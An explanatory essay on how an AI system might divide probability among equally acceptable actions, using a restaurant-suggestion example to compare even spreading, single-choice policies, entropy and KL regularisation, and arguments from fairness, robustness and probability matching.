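# Should an aligned AI spread its choices evenly over equally acceptable actions?

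## What it means for several actions to be equally acceptable

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, answers a request by giving each possible reply a probability and then, in effect, picking one at random according to those probabilities. Developers train the model so that good replies become likely and bad ones unlikely. But many requests have several good replies, and the usual training objectives do not specify how to divide the probability among them. This question belongs to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, because it concerns what a system should do when those intentions allow more than one action. Economists and philosophers have long studied the same problem in people, mostly under the names indifference and incommensurability.

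Suppose a user asks for one dinner suggestion. Restaurants A, B, C and D meet all the user's requirements, and restaurant E is closed tonight. The base model (a language model trained only to predict text) gives A to E the probabilities 0.63, 0.18, 0.072, 0.018 and 0.10. That list is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. A *reward* is the number used to score an action in training, here 1 for each open restaurant and 0 for the closed one. The *acceptable set* is all the actions that meet the standard, here A to D. Two or more actions form a *tie* when they have the same score under the standard.

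Nobody is harmed if one diner hears about A rather than D, but chatbots now make a great many such suggestions. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) sent nearly a million restaurant queries to five language models, using 320 invented user profiles in each of 304 neighbourhoods across five US cities. In one version, they gave the model 100 real venues from a neighbourhood and told it to select ten. On average, 41.5% of the venues were never selected for any profile. If the models had picked ten at random each time, the chance of a given venue being left out all 320 times would be 0.9 to the power 320, effectively zero. The researchers did not check that the venues suited each user equally well, so some of this concentration may reflect real differences in quality.

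### Ties, near ties, unrankable options and ignorance

People describe actions as equally acceptable in at least four situations, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

In an exact tie, the standard gives the actions the same score, and closer inspection will not separate them. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) accordingly defines an optimal policy as any policy that puts all its probability on the best-scoring actions, however it divides that probability among them. Pass-or-fail scoring produces many exact ties. Such a tie depends more on the standard than on the restaurants, and a reward that also counted how far the user has to walk would probably break it. Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, credits Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser with reserving "choosing" for cases where differences in preference determine which option is taken. Taking one of several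 options without any such difference is called "picking".

Two actions are nearly tied when the difference between them is too small to matter or too small to estimate reliably. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, model near ties with a threshold that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which one option counts as better only if its utility exceeds the other's by more than a noticeable amount. A diner who ignores differences of a dollar finds a $20 dinner as good as a $21 one, and the $21 dinner as good as a $22 one, yet she may still prefer paying $20 to paying $22. Near equality is therefore not transitive, as exact equality is, so which actions count as equally acceptable depends on which action the comparison starts from.

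A system that always takes the top-scoring action ignores how close the scores are, so it picks an action scored 0.801 over one scored 0.800 every time. Xu shows why this makes behaviour unstable. When a reward model (a program used in place of human raters) gives several actions almost the same value, a tiny change in its scores can switch the optimal policy abruptly from one action to another. Developers can also exploit this, since a small bonus for correct formatting or a small penalty for wordiness may be enough to change which action scores highest.

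Two options can seem neither better nor worse than each other without being equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Incommensurable Values* presents Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or a clarinettist and finds neither career better. If the careers were exactly equal, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one. It does not seem to, which suggests that the careers are not equal. Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases. Ruth Chang argues that the options stand in a fourth relation, "on a par", distinct from better, worse and equal. John Broome holds that "better" is vague, in the way "bald" is.

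A reward function cannot represent options that can't be ranked, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Training on a single score therefore turns such options into ties or preferences. Which options are acceptable also depends on what counts as a justified choice. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished a demanding test, which requires the chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative, from a weaker one, which requires only that it be no worse than any of them. If no two options can be ranked, every option passes the weaker test and none passes the demanding one. On another view, an option need only be good enough. The list of dinner requirements works this way, since A and D both pass even if A is nicer.

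Ignorance is another case, in which one action is better but the system does not know which. Suppose the user firmly prefers either A's cuisine or B's, and the system thinks each is equally likely to be the favourite. If suggesting the favourite earns a reward of 1 and suggesting the other earns 0, both suggestions have an expected reward of 0.5. Asking the user would raise the expected reward to 1, whereas asking a user who had no preference would gain nothing. Some philosophers think that all apparently unrankable options are of this kind, and that we could rank them if we knew more.

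Behaviour alone is often a poor guide to which of these situations holds. Ok and Tserenjigmid consider a person who takes *x* over *y* 99 times in 100. She might be indifferent and usually break ties in favour of *x*, but it is more natural to think that she prefers *x* and occasionally slips. The base model's 0.63 for A and 0.018 for D are similarly ambiguous. Some patterns are more informative. Someone who splits evenly between *x* and *y*, and between *x* and *z*, but always takes *y* over *z*, cannot be indifferent in both of the first two comparisons, so indecision is the more likely explanation.

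### Why expected reward leaves the choice open

Reinforcement learning, the form of training that works by trial and reward, looks for a policy with the highest expected reward. Writing π(a) for the probability of action *a* and R(a) for its reward, the quantity is:

expected reward = Σ π(a) · R(a)

The expression is linear in the probabilities, meaning that each probability appears once, multiplied by a fixed number. With rewards of 1 and 0, the sum is the probability of naming an open restaurant. The base model scores 0.90. Moving the remaining 0.10 from E to the open restaurants raises the score to 1. Moving probability from A to D then leaves the score unchanged, because the amount subtracted from A's term equals the amount added to D's.

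Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, make this argument for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. A policy scores 1 whether it always gives the same correct answer, gives every correct answer equal probability, or mixes correct answers in any other proportion. Once a policy gives only correct answers, the objective does not push it toward any particular mix of them. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the result as an infinite set of best distributions, with none singled out.

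Even when several answers are equally acceptable, training often leaves models close to giving just one. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) found that seven leading models reached fewer than 1.5 effective solutions on problems with up to 355 solutions.

The linearity argument assumes that reward attaches to one action at a time. Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, describe a man who eats scrambled eggs on about 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest, and who would be less happy with eggs every day. He wants the mixture, which can't be captured by scoring each breakfast separately. A user who asks for a restaurant every Friday may also want a mixture. A reward that scored a whole month of suggestions could score an even spread differently from the same restaurant repeated, and the tie would disappear.

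### Two formulas that do pick out a policy

To single out one of the tied policies, an objective needs a term that depends on the shape of the distribution. One such term is *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) · log₂ π(a)

The result is in bits. A choice whose outcome is certain has entropy 0, and a choice among four equally likely options has entropy 2. In the formulas below, "log" means the natural logarithm, which changes only the unit.

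Adding τ times the entropy to the expected reward gives an objective whose best solution is the *softmax* policy:

π(a) ∝ exp(R(a)/τ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so each action's probability is its value on the right-hand side divided by the total for all actions. The number τ is the *temperature*. At τ = 0.1, each open restaurant gets a weight of exp(10), about 22,026, and the closed one gets exp(0), which is 1. A to D then each have a probability of almost exactly 0.25, and E has about one chance in 88,000. A very high temperature would bring all five probabilities close to 0.20.

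When two actions have nearly equal rewards, softmax gives both some probability, whereas a rule that takes the top score always picks the higher one. With a gap of 0.01 between the rewards, the odds in favour of the better action are about 1.1 to 1 at τ = 0.1 and about 22,000 to 1 at τ = 0.001. Xu proves that an entropy term makes the policy change gradually as the reward changes, though it also keeps some probability on worse actions. One can also use the softmax formula to infer rewards from choice frequencies. Tolpin and Dobkin calculate that a person who goes to one of two bars 55% of the time behaves, at τ = 1, like a softmax chooser whose reward for that bar is 0.2 higher. A strict reward maximiser with the same preference would never visit the other bar.

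The other standard term compares the policy with a *reference distribution*, π_ref, a trusted distribution that serves as the starting point. Here it is the base model's. *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a policy departs from it:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) · log [π(a)/π_ref(a)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The KL-regularised objective subtracts β times this divergence from the expected reward, so β sets the price of departing from the reference:

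J(π) = Σ π(a) · R(a) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that this is the objective in a popular recipe for training language models on human preferences. They read it as a form of belief updating, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The best policy under it is:

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(R(a)/β) / Z

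where Z is the total of π_ref(a) · exp(R(a)/β) over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The derivation is short, and Dymetman gives a version of it. Since R(a) equals β · log exp(R(a)/β), both parts of the objective fit under one sum:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(a) · log [π(a) / (π_ref(a) · exp(R(a)/β))]

The denominator inside the logarithm is Z · π*(a). Taking Z out of the sum leaves:

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

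Only the second term depends on π. It is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only maximum. *Advantage Matching* (2026) derives the same uniqueness from the objective's strict concavity, which means that it curves downward everywhere and cannot have a flat top.

For the dinner request with β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the base probabilities of A to D by 22,026 and leaves E's at 0.10. The total Z is about 19,824. E's probability falls to about five in a million, and A to D get almost exactly their base probabilities divided by 0.90, which are 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02.

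The proportions among A to D would be the same for any positive β. A and B have equal rewards, so the exponential factor cancels from their ratio, which stays at 0.63 to 0.18, or 3.5 to 1. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) make the same point about any two equally correct outputs in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. β controls how much probability E, the closed restaurant, keeps. At β = 1, E keeps nearly 4%, and the open restaurants still share the rest 70:20:8:2.

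As β approaches zero, the probability of E falls to zero and the policy becomes the base model restricted to acceptable answers, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Anyone can sample from it without further training by drawing from the base model until the answer is not E. Dymetman proves that, among policies that never give an unacceptable answer, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. The candidates compare as follows for the dinner request.

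| Policy | A | B | C | D | E | Expected reward | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence from base model (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Even spread | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.18 |
| Single choice of A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Base proportions, E removed | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 1.23 | 0.15 |

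By this measure, always naming A departs less from the base model than an even spread does, because the base model already favours A heavily.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the identity that connects the two formulas: minus the KL divergence equals the entropy plus Σ π(a) · log π_ref(a). If the reference gives every action the same probability, the added sum is a constant, so penalising divergence is the same as rewarding entropy. Softmax is thus the KL-regularised optimum for a uniform reference. Much of the disagreement about ties is therefore about which reference to use. What counts as "uniform" also depends on how one counts actions, for instance whether a restaurant with two branches counts once or twice.

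There are four main positions on how an AI system should choose between equally acceptable actions. The first is that it should spread its choices evenly, giving every acceptable action the same probability. The second is that it should follow a single-choice policy, always taking the same one of the best actions in a given situation. The third is that it should rule out unacceptable actions and keep the rest in the same proportions as in a trusted reference distribution. The fourth is that it needs to choose randomly only where a settled preference would be dangerous, such as a preference about its own shutdown, and may choose in any way elsewhere.

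## The case for spreading probability evenly

The oldest argument for equal probabilities is about belief. In his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace defined an event's probability as the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number of all possible cases, provided that we are equally uncertain about each case. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the rule its modern name, the *principle of indifference*, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). If nothing we know favours one alternative over another, each has the same probability relative to what we know. For example, if we know only that a friend is eating at restaurant A, B, C or D tonight, each has a probability of 1/4. Keynes accepted the principle only with restrictions, because the answer depends on how one divides up the alternatives.

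### Jaynes's maximum-entropy rule

People usually know something more, but often not enough to settle the probabilities. For such cases, the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a more general rule in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), which is to choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits the known facts. He described the result as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

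In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) defended the maximum-entropy rule by appealing to consistency. Two people with the same relevant information should assign the same probabilities, whatever their personal opinions, so a method for turning information into probabilities has to give a single answer. The maximum-entropy rule does this, and it is intuitively appealing because it assumes as little as possible about what is unknown.

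When the only known fact is that there are n alternatives, the rule gives the even distribution. Write u for the distribution that gives each alternative a probability of 1/n. For any distribution π:

log n − H(π) = Σ π(a) · log [n · π(a)] = KL(π‖u)

The divergence is positive unless π equals u, so the entropy reaches its maximum, log n, only when π is even. For the four open restaurants, the base proportions with E removed have an entropy 0.77 bits below that maximum.

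Further facts make the distribution uneven, but only as much as is needed to fit them. Jaynes's example is an impurity atom that may sit at any of n sites in a crystal. X-ray measurements show that the atom moderately favours some sites, with a cosine that depends on the site's position averaging 0.3. The maximum-entropy distribution gives each site a probability proportional to exp(λ · cosine), with λ about 0.63. This is the softmax formula with the cosine in place of the reward and λ in place of 1/τ. Similarly, someone who knew only that a model names an open restaurant 90% of the time would give A to D probabilities of 0.225 each and E 0.10. Someone who knew the base model's whole list would end up with the list itself.

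### From belief to action

Jaynes's probabilities describe a state of knowledge, whereas a policy's probabilities describe what a system will do. In his account of decision theory, beliefs and a loss function, which states how bad each result would be, together determine the best decision. Suppose a system is rewarded only for naming the user's favourite among A to D and thinks each is equally likely to be the favourite. Every suggestion then has the same expected reward, and so does every way of randomizing among them, so the even belief gives the system no reason to spread its choices evenly.

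Choosing actions in proportion to beliefs can also do harm. If A had a 0.7 probability of being the favourite and the other three restaurants had 0.1 each, a system that always named A would be right 70% of the time. A system that named each restaurant with a probability equal to its chance of being the favourite would be right only 52% of the time (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²).

The argument from consistency is stronger. Jaynes also derived probabilities by looking for changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one. If a system has the same information about A and B, swapping their names is such a change, so a policy that depends only on that information must treat them alike. For the four open restaurants, only an even spread stays the same under every such swap. A system that always picks A must be relying on something irrelevant to dinner, such as alphabetical order.

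It is not clear that favoring some equally acceptable actions over others is a fault. Two people who draw different conclusions from the same evidence disagree about the world, but two systems can name different open restaurants without disagreeing about anything. An argument for choosing evenly therefore has to show that choosing unevenly leaves someone worse off.

### When an acceptable option disappears

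Favoring some acceptable options over others could be harmful if a favored option disappears after training. Lochab and colleagues consider a change that disables up to s of the correct answers, chosen to do the most damage. They prove that an even spread keeps more probability on the remaining answers than any other policy does.

Suppose a change removes s of the m acceptable actions, where s is at least 1 but less than m. The worst such change removes the s most probable ones. The average of the s largest numbers in a list is never below the average of the whole list, which is 1/m for a policy that gives only acceptable answers. Such a policy therefore loses at least s/m in the worst case and keeps at most 1 − s/m. It keeps exactly that much only if the s largest probabilities have the same average as the rest, which requires all m to be equal. Putting probability on unacceptable actions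 cannot help, since it leaves less for the acceptable ones. For the dinner request, the policies keep the following probabilities on open restaurants.

| Policy | Worst closure of one | Worst closure of two | Average, if each of the four is equally likely to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Base proportions, E removed | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Single choice of A | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

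The last column is the same for every policy because closing one option at random removes a quarter of the probability on average, however the policy divides it. Spreading probability evenly reduces the worst-case loss but not the average loss. The worst case matters more if someone is choosing which option to disable, or if popularity causes the problem, as when A fills up because so many chatbots recommend it.

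A policy that detects the loss can choose again. A chatbot that checks opening hours will suggest B when A closes and will always succeed, while one that spreads its suggestions evenly without checking will fail one time in four. Where checking is possible, it protects much better than spreading does, so the theorem matters mainly for systems that cannot check or that find out too late.

Even then, the user may be able to ask again. If A has closed and the user asks three times without explaining why, independent draws from the even spread will include an open restaurant 98% of the time, compared with 66% for the base proportions and 0% for the single-choice policy. A model whose training has nearly eliminated B, C and D may also have trouble producing them when asked for another choice. This is a reason for a system to keep a list of all four, but it could do that and still recommend only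 one.

### Soft reinforcement learning

A robot makes many choices in a row, and an early choice can affect which options remain later. *Soft reinforcement learning*, also known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, adds an entropy bonus at every step. Brian Ziebart and colleagues published an early version in 2008. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, extended the approach to neural networks that can represent complicated mixtures of behaviour. The policy maximises the expected total, over all steps, of:

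r(s, a) + τ · H(π(·|s))

Here s is the state, meaning the situation at that step, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking action *a* in it. The solution uses two quantities. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* in state s, including later rewards and entropy bonuses. V(s), the soft value function, is the value of being in state s before choosing:

V(s) = τ · log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

The best policy is then softmax with Q in place of the reward:

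π(a|s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/τ)

To find these values, an algorithm starts with a guess for Q and computes V from it. It then replaces each Q with the immediate reward plus the expected V of the next state (usually discounted), and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

As τ approaches zero, V(s) approaches the largest Q, and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. At any positive τ, V rises with the number of good actions. A state with four actions worth 1 each has a value of 1 + τ · log 4, or 1.139 at τ = 0.1, while a state with only one such action has a value of 1. The policy is therefore more likely to choose states that leave more good options open. Suppose one street has four open restaurants and another has one, all worth 1, and walking down either street doesn't change the reward. With no discount, the soft policy takes the first street four times in five,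 so each restaurant gets a fifth of the visits.

However, an entropy bonus also gives up some reward in exchange for variety when the options aren't equally good. If the lone restaurant were worth 1.1, a strict reward maximiser would go there every time, but the soft policy at τ = 0.1 would go there only about 40% of the time.

Haarnoja and colleagues describe the aim as learning all the ways of performing a task instead of just the best one. They argue that a robot that has learned many ways of moving forward should be easier to retrain for a particular gait and have more ways to recover when something disturbs it.

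Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, gave the claim about disturbances a mathematical basis. They proved that the entropy-regularised objective equals the reward a policy can count on when an adversary alters the reward function within certain limits. A one-step version is short enough to derive here. Suppose there are n actions, and the adversary looks at the policy and lowers the reward of each action by an amount d(a), which may be negative. The limit is that the average of exp(d(a)/τ) over the n actions must not exceed 1. The expected damage is Σ π(a) · d(a). Because the logarithm curves downward:

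Σ π(a) · log [exp(d(a)/τ) / (n · π(a))] ≤ log [(1/n) · Σ exp(d(a)/τ)] ≤ 0

Rearranging gives a ceiling on the damage:

Σ π(a) · d(a) ≤ τ · Σ π(a) · log [n · π(a)] = τ · [log n − H(π)]

The adversary reaches this ceiling by setting d(a) = τ · log [n · π(a)], which takes most from the actions that the policy uses most. In the worst case, the policy's expected reward is therefore:

Σ π(a) · R(a) + τ · H(π) − τ · log n

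The last term does not depend on the policy, so maximising the worst-case reward is the same as maximising expected reward plus the entropy bonus. For the five restaurants at τ = 0.1, always naming A guarantees an expected reward of about 0.84, and spreading choices evenly over A to D guarantees about 0.98.

Eysenbach and Levine also proved a guarantee against changes in how the environment responds to actions, and tested the idea on simulated robots. In one task, a robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. The policy from standard training almost always hit the obstacle, while the soft policy often went around it because it had learned many routes. In another task, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the most damaging way to move the hole. Only the soft policy still succeeded when they moved it by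 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and both policies failed when they moved it further.

The guarantees have limits. Protecting a given reward against changes in the environment requires training on a more pessimistic version of it, which is often hard to compute. Eysenbach and Levine also found that only relatively large entropy bonuses gave much protection. This is a problem for anyone who wants the bonus only to break ties, because a large bonus also puts probability on bad actions.

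### How an entropy bonus favours bad actions

With a single unacceptable action, as in the dinner example, the cost is tiny. But an entropy bonus rewards spreading over all actions, good or bad, and bad ones are usually far more numerous. If there are m good actions with a reward of 1 and N bad ones with a reward of 0, the softmax formula gives:

bad share = N / [N + m · exp(1/τ)]

Suppose a policy has 4 good outputs and a million bad ones to choose from. At a temperature τ of 0.1, each good output is about 22,000 times as likely as each bad one, but the bad ones together still have about 92% of the probability. At τ = 0.05, their share is about 0.05%. The two groups are equally likely at a τ of about 0.08, so a modest change in temperature can determine whether the policy is useful.

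Language models have far more than a million possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible replies of ten tokens. If only four were good, τ would have to be below about 0.009 for the good replies to get even half the probability. For replies of 1,000 tokens, τ would have to be below 0.0001. These figures describe the best policy under the formula. A real training run starts from a model that already avoids most nonsense and may stop long before reaching that policy.

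The policy that maximises expected reward plus τ times entropy gives every bad output some probability at every positive τ, because its softmax formula uses exponentials, which are never zero. This contradicts Theorem 5.2 of Lochab and colleagues, which would rule the problem out. The theorem states that, for every τ below some positive threshold, this policy gives bad outputs a probability of exactly zero and spreads the rest evenly over the good ones.

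The mistake is in the first step of the proof, which assumes that moving a small probability ε from bad outputs to a good one changes the entropy by at most a constant times ε. This fails near zero because the entropy contains the term −ε · log ε, and −log ε grows without limit as ε shrinks. For example, if we start with an even spread over A to D at τ = 0.1 and move a probability of 0.00001 to E, taking it equally from the others, the expected reward falls by 0.00001 but the entropy bonus rises by about 0.000011, so the objective improves. The theorem is true only in the limit, with the softmax policy approaching the even spread over good outputs as τ approaches zero.

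In a small test by Lochab and colleagues with 20 possible outputs, 3 of them correct, raising the entropy bonus moved more and more probability onto incorrect outputs. They also examine a common training method that scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same question. When all the sampled answers are correct, the reward gives no signal, so the bonus alone drives the update and pushes probability toward wrong answers too. On mathematics problems, the best of four bonus sizes raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 64 attempts only from 81.85% to 82.04%.

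The bonus has also performed poorly where the reward comes from an imperfect model of human preferences. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained two small language models to write summaries, using either an entropy bonus or a penalty for departing from a reference model. With the bonus, every version of the larger model was no better than before this training, because it had learned to raise its score at the expense of quality. The reference penalty gave good results even with a learning rate at least ten times as high. The smaller model did reasonably well with a bonus at a low learning rate, but about as well without one. In the runs that failed, entropy tended to rise.

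These failures count against spreading probability over every option, but they leave open the case for spreading it evenly over the acceptable ones. Lochab and colleagues' alternative accordingly compares correct answers only with one another, so it needs a reliable way to tell which answers are correct.

### Lotteries between people

Fairness is a reason to randomise even when nothing will go wrong. If two patients need the only available kidney and are alike in every relevant respect, many people think that a doctor should draw lots. Expected utility does not explain why, because if giving the kidney to either patient has the same utility, so does any lottery between them. Piller recounts in *Treating Broome Fairly* that the economist Peter Diamond made this objection in 1967 to John Harsanyi's derivation of utilitarianism from the axioms of expected utility. Diamond thought the lottery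 was better because it is fair.

Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, also argued that a utilitarian approach to such cases is inadequate. In his theory, fairness requires treating equal *claims* equally, where a claim is a reason to give someone a good because one owes it to her. Piller explains that giving the kidney to nobody would be perfectly fair, but the benefit of saving a life outweighs this fairness. A lottery is second best because, although it leaves one patient without a kidney, it gives both the same chance, and Broome regards a chance as a partial substitute for the good itself.

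Broome allows the fairness of a lottery to outweigh some unfairness in the outcome. Lazenby (2014) argues that this is a mistake, and that a lottery's fairness should count only after fairness in the outcome. This objection has little effect on the choice between drawing lots and simply handing the kidney to one of two equal claimants. One patient gets the kidney either way, so the outcomes are equally fair, and the lottery's fairness can still be a reason to draw lots.

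Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's theory to software that ranks people for jobs, medical treatment or public assistance. Such software usually selects the top-ranked candidates every time. They argue that this ignores the claims of everyone just below the cut-off and treats uncertain predictions as if they were certain. It can also exclude the same people everywhere. They report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor's hiring software, so one model's errors may lead many companies to reject the same applicant.

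Suppose 400 equally qualified people apply to three employers, each of which interviews 100. If all three use the same ranking, 300 applicants get no interview. If each employer instead chooses at random, an average of about 169 get none (400 × 0.75³). The random draws must be independent, because three employers sharing one random list would again exclude 300.

When claims are unequal, Jain and colleagues favour a weighted lottery, which gives stronger claims a better chance. By their standard, an equal-chance lottery would be unfair because it ignores the difference. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can still produce a grossly unfair result, because someone with a very weak claim may win. Jain and colleagues illustrate his point with two patients whose chances of surviving with a kidney are 0.99 and 0.01. In response, they propose a partial lottery, which gives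 some places directly to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots only among those near the cut-off.

In their simulations, allocating half the places by lottery reduced expected utility by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one setting, the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected fell by more than 20% for a 2% loss of utility. They also tested the method on Swiss unemployment records from 2003, aiming to direct help to people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Picking the top quarter of predictions found such people only about 63% of the time, which shows how uncertain the ranking was. Randomising half the places near the cut-off lowered that success rate by just 0.8%.

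Another objection is that nobody can measure claims well enough to set the weights. Jain and colleagues reply that every allocation rule faces this problem, including rules that maximise utility, and that uncertainty is a reason not to exclude people over small differences in score. They do not recommend lotteries everywhere. A criminal court, for example, has to judge each defendant on the evidence, and defendants are not competing for a limited number of acquittals.

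The fairness argument applies to dinner only if the restaurants have claims. Piller notes that needing something does not by itself create a claim to it, since a cook who needs an onion has no claim on most people's onions. Restaurants need customers, but a private company's chatbot may owe them nothing. A city's official dining guide, however, might owe every licensed restaurant an equal chance. When the choice is between equally acceptable proofs of the same theorem, there are usually no claimants, so fairness gives no reason to spread probability among the proofs.

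## The case for always choosing one best action

Jaynes favoured even distributions for beliefs but saw little use for random action. In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) quotes Jaynes's view that for every randomised method, there is a non-randomised one that gets better results from the same data but requires more thinking.

The usual argument for this view is that a policy's expected reward is an average of its actions' rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.8, always choosing A earns 1, while choosing each half the time earns 0.9 on average. A mixture does as well as the best single action only when every action in it is one of the best. Icard explains that this holds even under uncertainty about the world, as long as the decision-maker has a probability for each possible state and judges actions by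 expected utility. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, concludes that such a decision-maker may toss a coin only when indifferent between the options, and even then never has to.

The same holds for a series of choices, under some conditions. In a *Markov decision process*, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, the system can always observe its current state, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Then some deterministic policy, which assigns a single action to each state, is at least as good as any policy that randomises.

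To see why, take any policy π, and let V(s) and Q(s, a) be the values of states and actions as in soft reinforcement learning, but without entropy bonuses and with π making all later choices:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) · Q(s, a) ≤ max Q(s, a)

Let d be the rule that takes an action with the highest Q in each state. Following d for one step and then returning to π is at least as good as following π throughout. Following d for two steps before returning to π is at least as good as following it for one, because the same inequality holds in whatever state the first step leads to. As the number of steps grows, discounting makes the rewards earned after returning to π negligible, so d is at least as good as π. We can then improve d in the same way. Since there are only finitely many deterministic policies, the improvements must stop, and they stop at a policy that is optimal in every state.

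The theorem guarantees that at least one optimal policy is deterministic. When actions A to D tie, choosing evenly among them is also optimal. A designer can therefore have the AI always choose the same one without losing reward, but needs some other reason to prefer this to an even spread.

### Probability matching

When the options aren't tied, choosing each in proportion to its probability of being right lowers the success rate, as the example of the user's favourite restaurant showed. Psychologists call this *probability matching*, and people often do it. Suppose one of two answers is right 70% of the time and the other 30%, in random order. Matching succeeds 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while always giving the likelier answer succeeds 70% of the time. If the likelier answer is right with probability p, matching lowers the success rate by (1 − p)(2p − 1). This loss is largest at p =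 0.75, at 12.5 percentage points, and is zero at p = 0.5, when the answers are tied.

Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, gave people and Guinea baboons very similar tasks. Each person chose between shapes on a screen 240 times and earned money for correct choices. With two shapes, correct 70% and 30% of the time, only 5 of 20 people were choosing the best shape nearly every time by the end. With three shapes, correct 70%, 15% and 15% of the time, 12 of 20 were. Doubling the number of rounds changed little, with 13 of 39 people choosing the best shape nearly every time when there were two shapes and 26 of 39 when there were three. The baboons, who worked for wheat pellets and had many more rounds, all settled on the best shape in both versions.

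At least some matching looks like a mistake, although some psychologists think it is more sensible than it seems. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, describe it as a by-product of searching for patterns. Someone who found a real pattern could be right more than 70% of the time, and Saldana and colleagues cite evidence that people who match in random sequences do better when a pattern exists. They think people stopped matching in the three-shape task because patterns there are harder to look for. But in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2009), people kept matching even when there was no pattern they could use, and many of them rated always choosing the likelier option as better after reading a description of it. Schulze (2020) suggests that discussion in small groups can also correct the mistake.

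A different defence of matching comes from evolution. Saldana and colleagues discuss a scenario of Brennan and Lo's in which, each generation, there is a 0.7 probability that all the animals choosing *a* reproduce and a 0.3 probability that only those choosing *b* do. If all the animals choose *a*, the population dies out the first time *a* fails. If a share f chooses *a*, the population grows by a factor proportional to f when *a* works and to 1 − f when *b* works. Its long-run growth then depends on 0.7 · log f + 0.3 · log (1 − f), which is highest when f matches the 0.7 probability that *a* works.

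This defence works only if results multiply, so that one total failure cancels every earlier success. The benefits of restaurant suggestions add up, so a bad dinner on Friday doesn't undo a good one on Thursday. The defence would be stronger for an AI system whose many copies could all fail together with no chance of recovery.

In an exact tie, matching does no worse than always choosing one action, so the experiments are not evidence against an even spread there. They do give reason to avoid spreading answers when a system doesn't know which answer is right but one is more likely to be.

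### What a fixed rule gains in a tie

Saldana and colleagues also ran a version in which a wrong choice led to a second try, so the baboons got their pellet whichever shape they touched first. Only 2 of the 13 kept choosing the better shape. Most began to touch the same place on the screen every time, whatever shape appeared there, which took almost no effort.

For an AI system, the clearest benefit of a fixed rule is coordination. Tolpin and Dobkin describe Bob and Alice, who want to meet at one of two bars, but Bob has left his phone at home. Bob goes to the first bar 55% of the time. In some earlier models, Alice responds by going there somewhat more often than before, but Tolpin and Dobkin point out that she should go there every time. If she also goes 55% of the time, they meet on 50.5% of evenings, and if she always goes, they meet on 55%. If Bob always went there too, they would meet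 every evening.

Suppose two friends separately ask a chatbot where to eat, and both hope to end up at the same place. They get the same answer one time in four if the chatbot spreads its choices evenly over A to D, and about 54% of the time if it keeps the base proportions with E removed. A single-choice policy always sends them to the same place.

A fixed rule also treats like cases alike. Under an even spread, two users who send the same request have the same chances but may get different answers, and if one user's answer turns out badly, nobody can tell her why she got it. This concern for fairness to users can conflict with the earlier argument for lotteries, which was based on the restaurants' claims. Which matters more depends on whether the system owes the restaurants anything.

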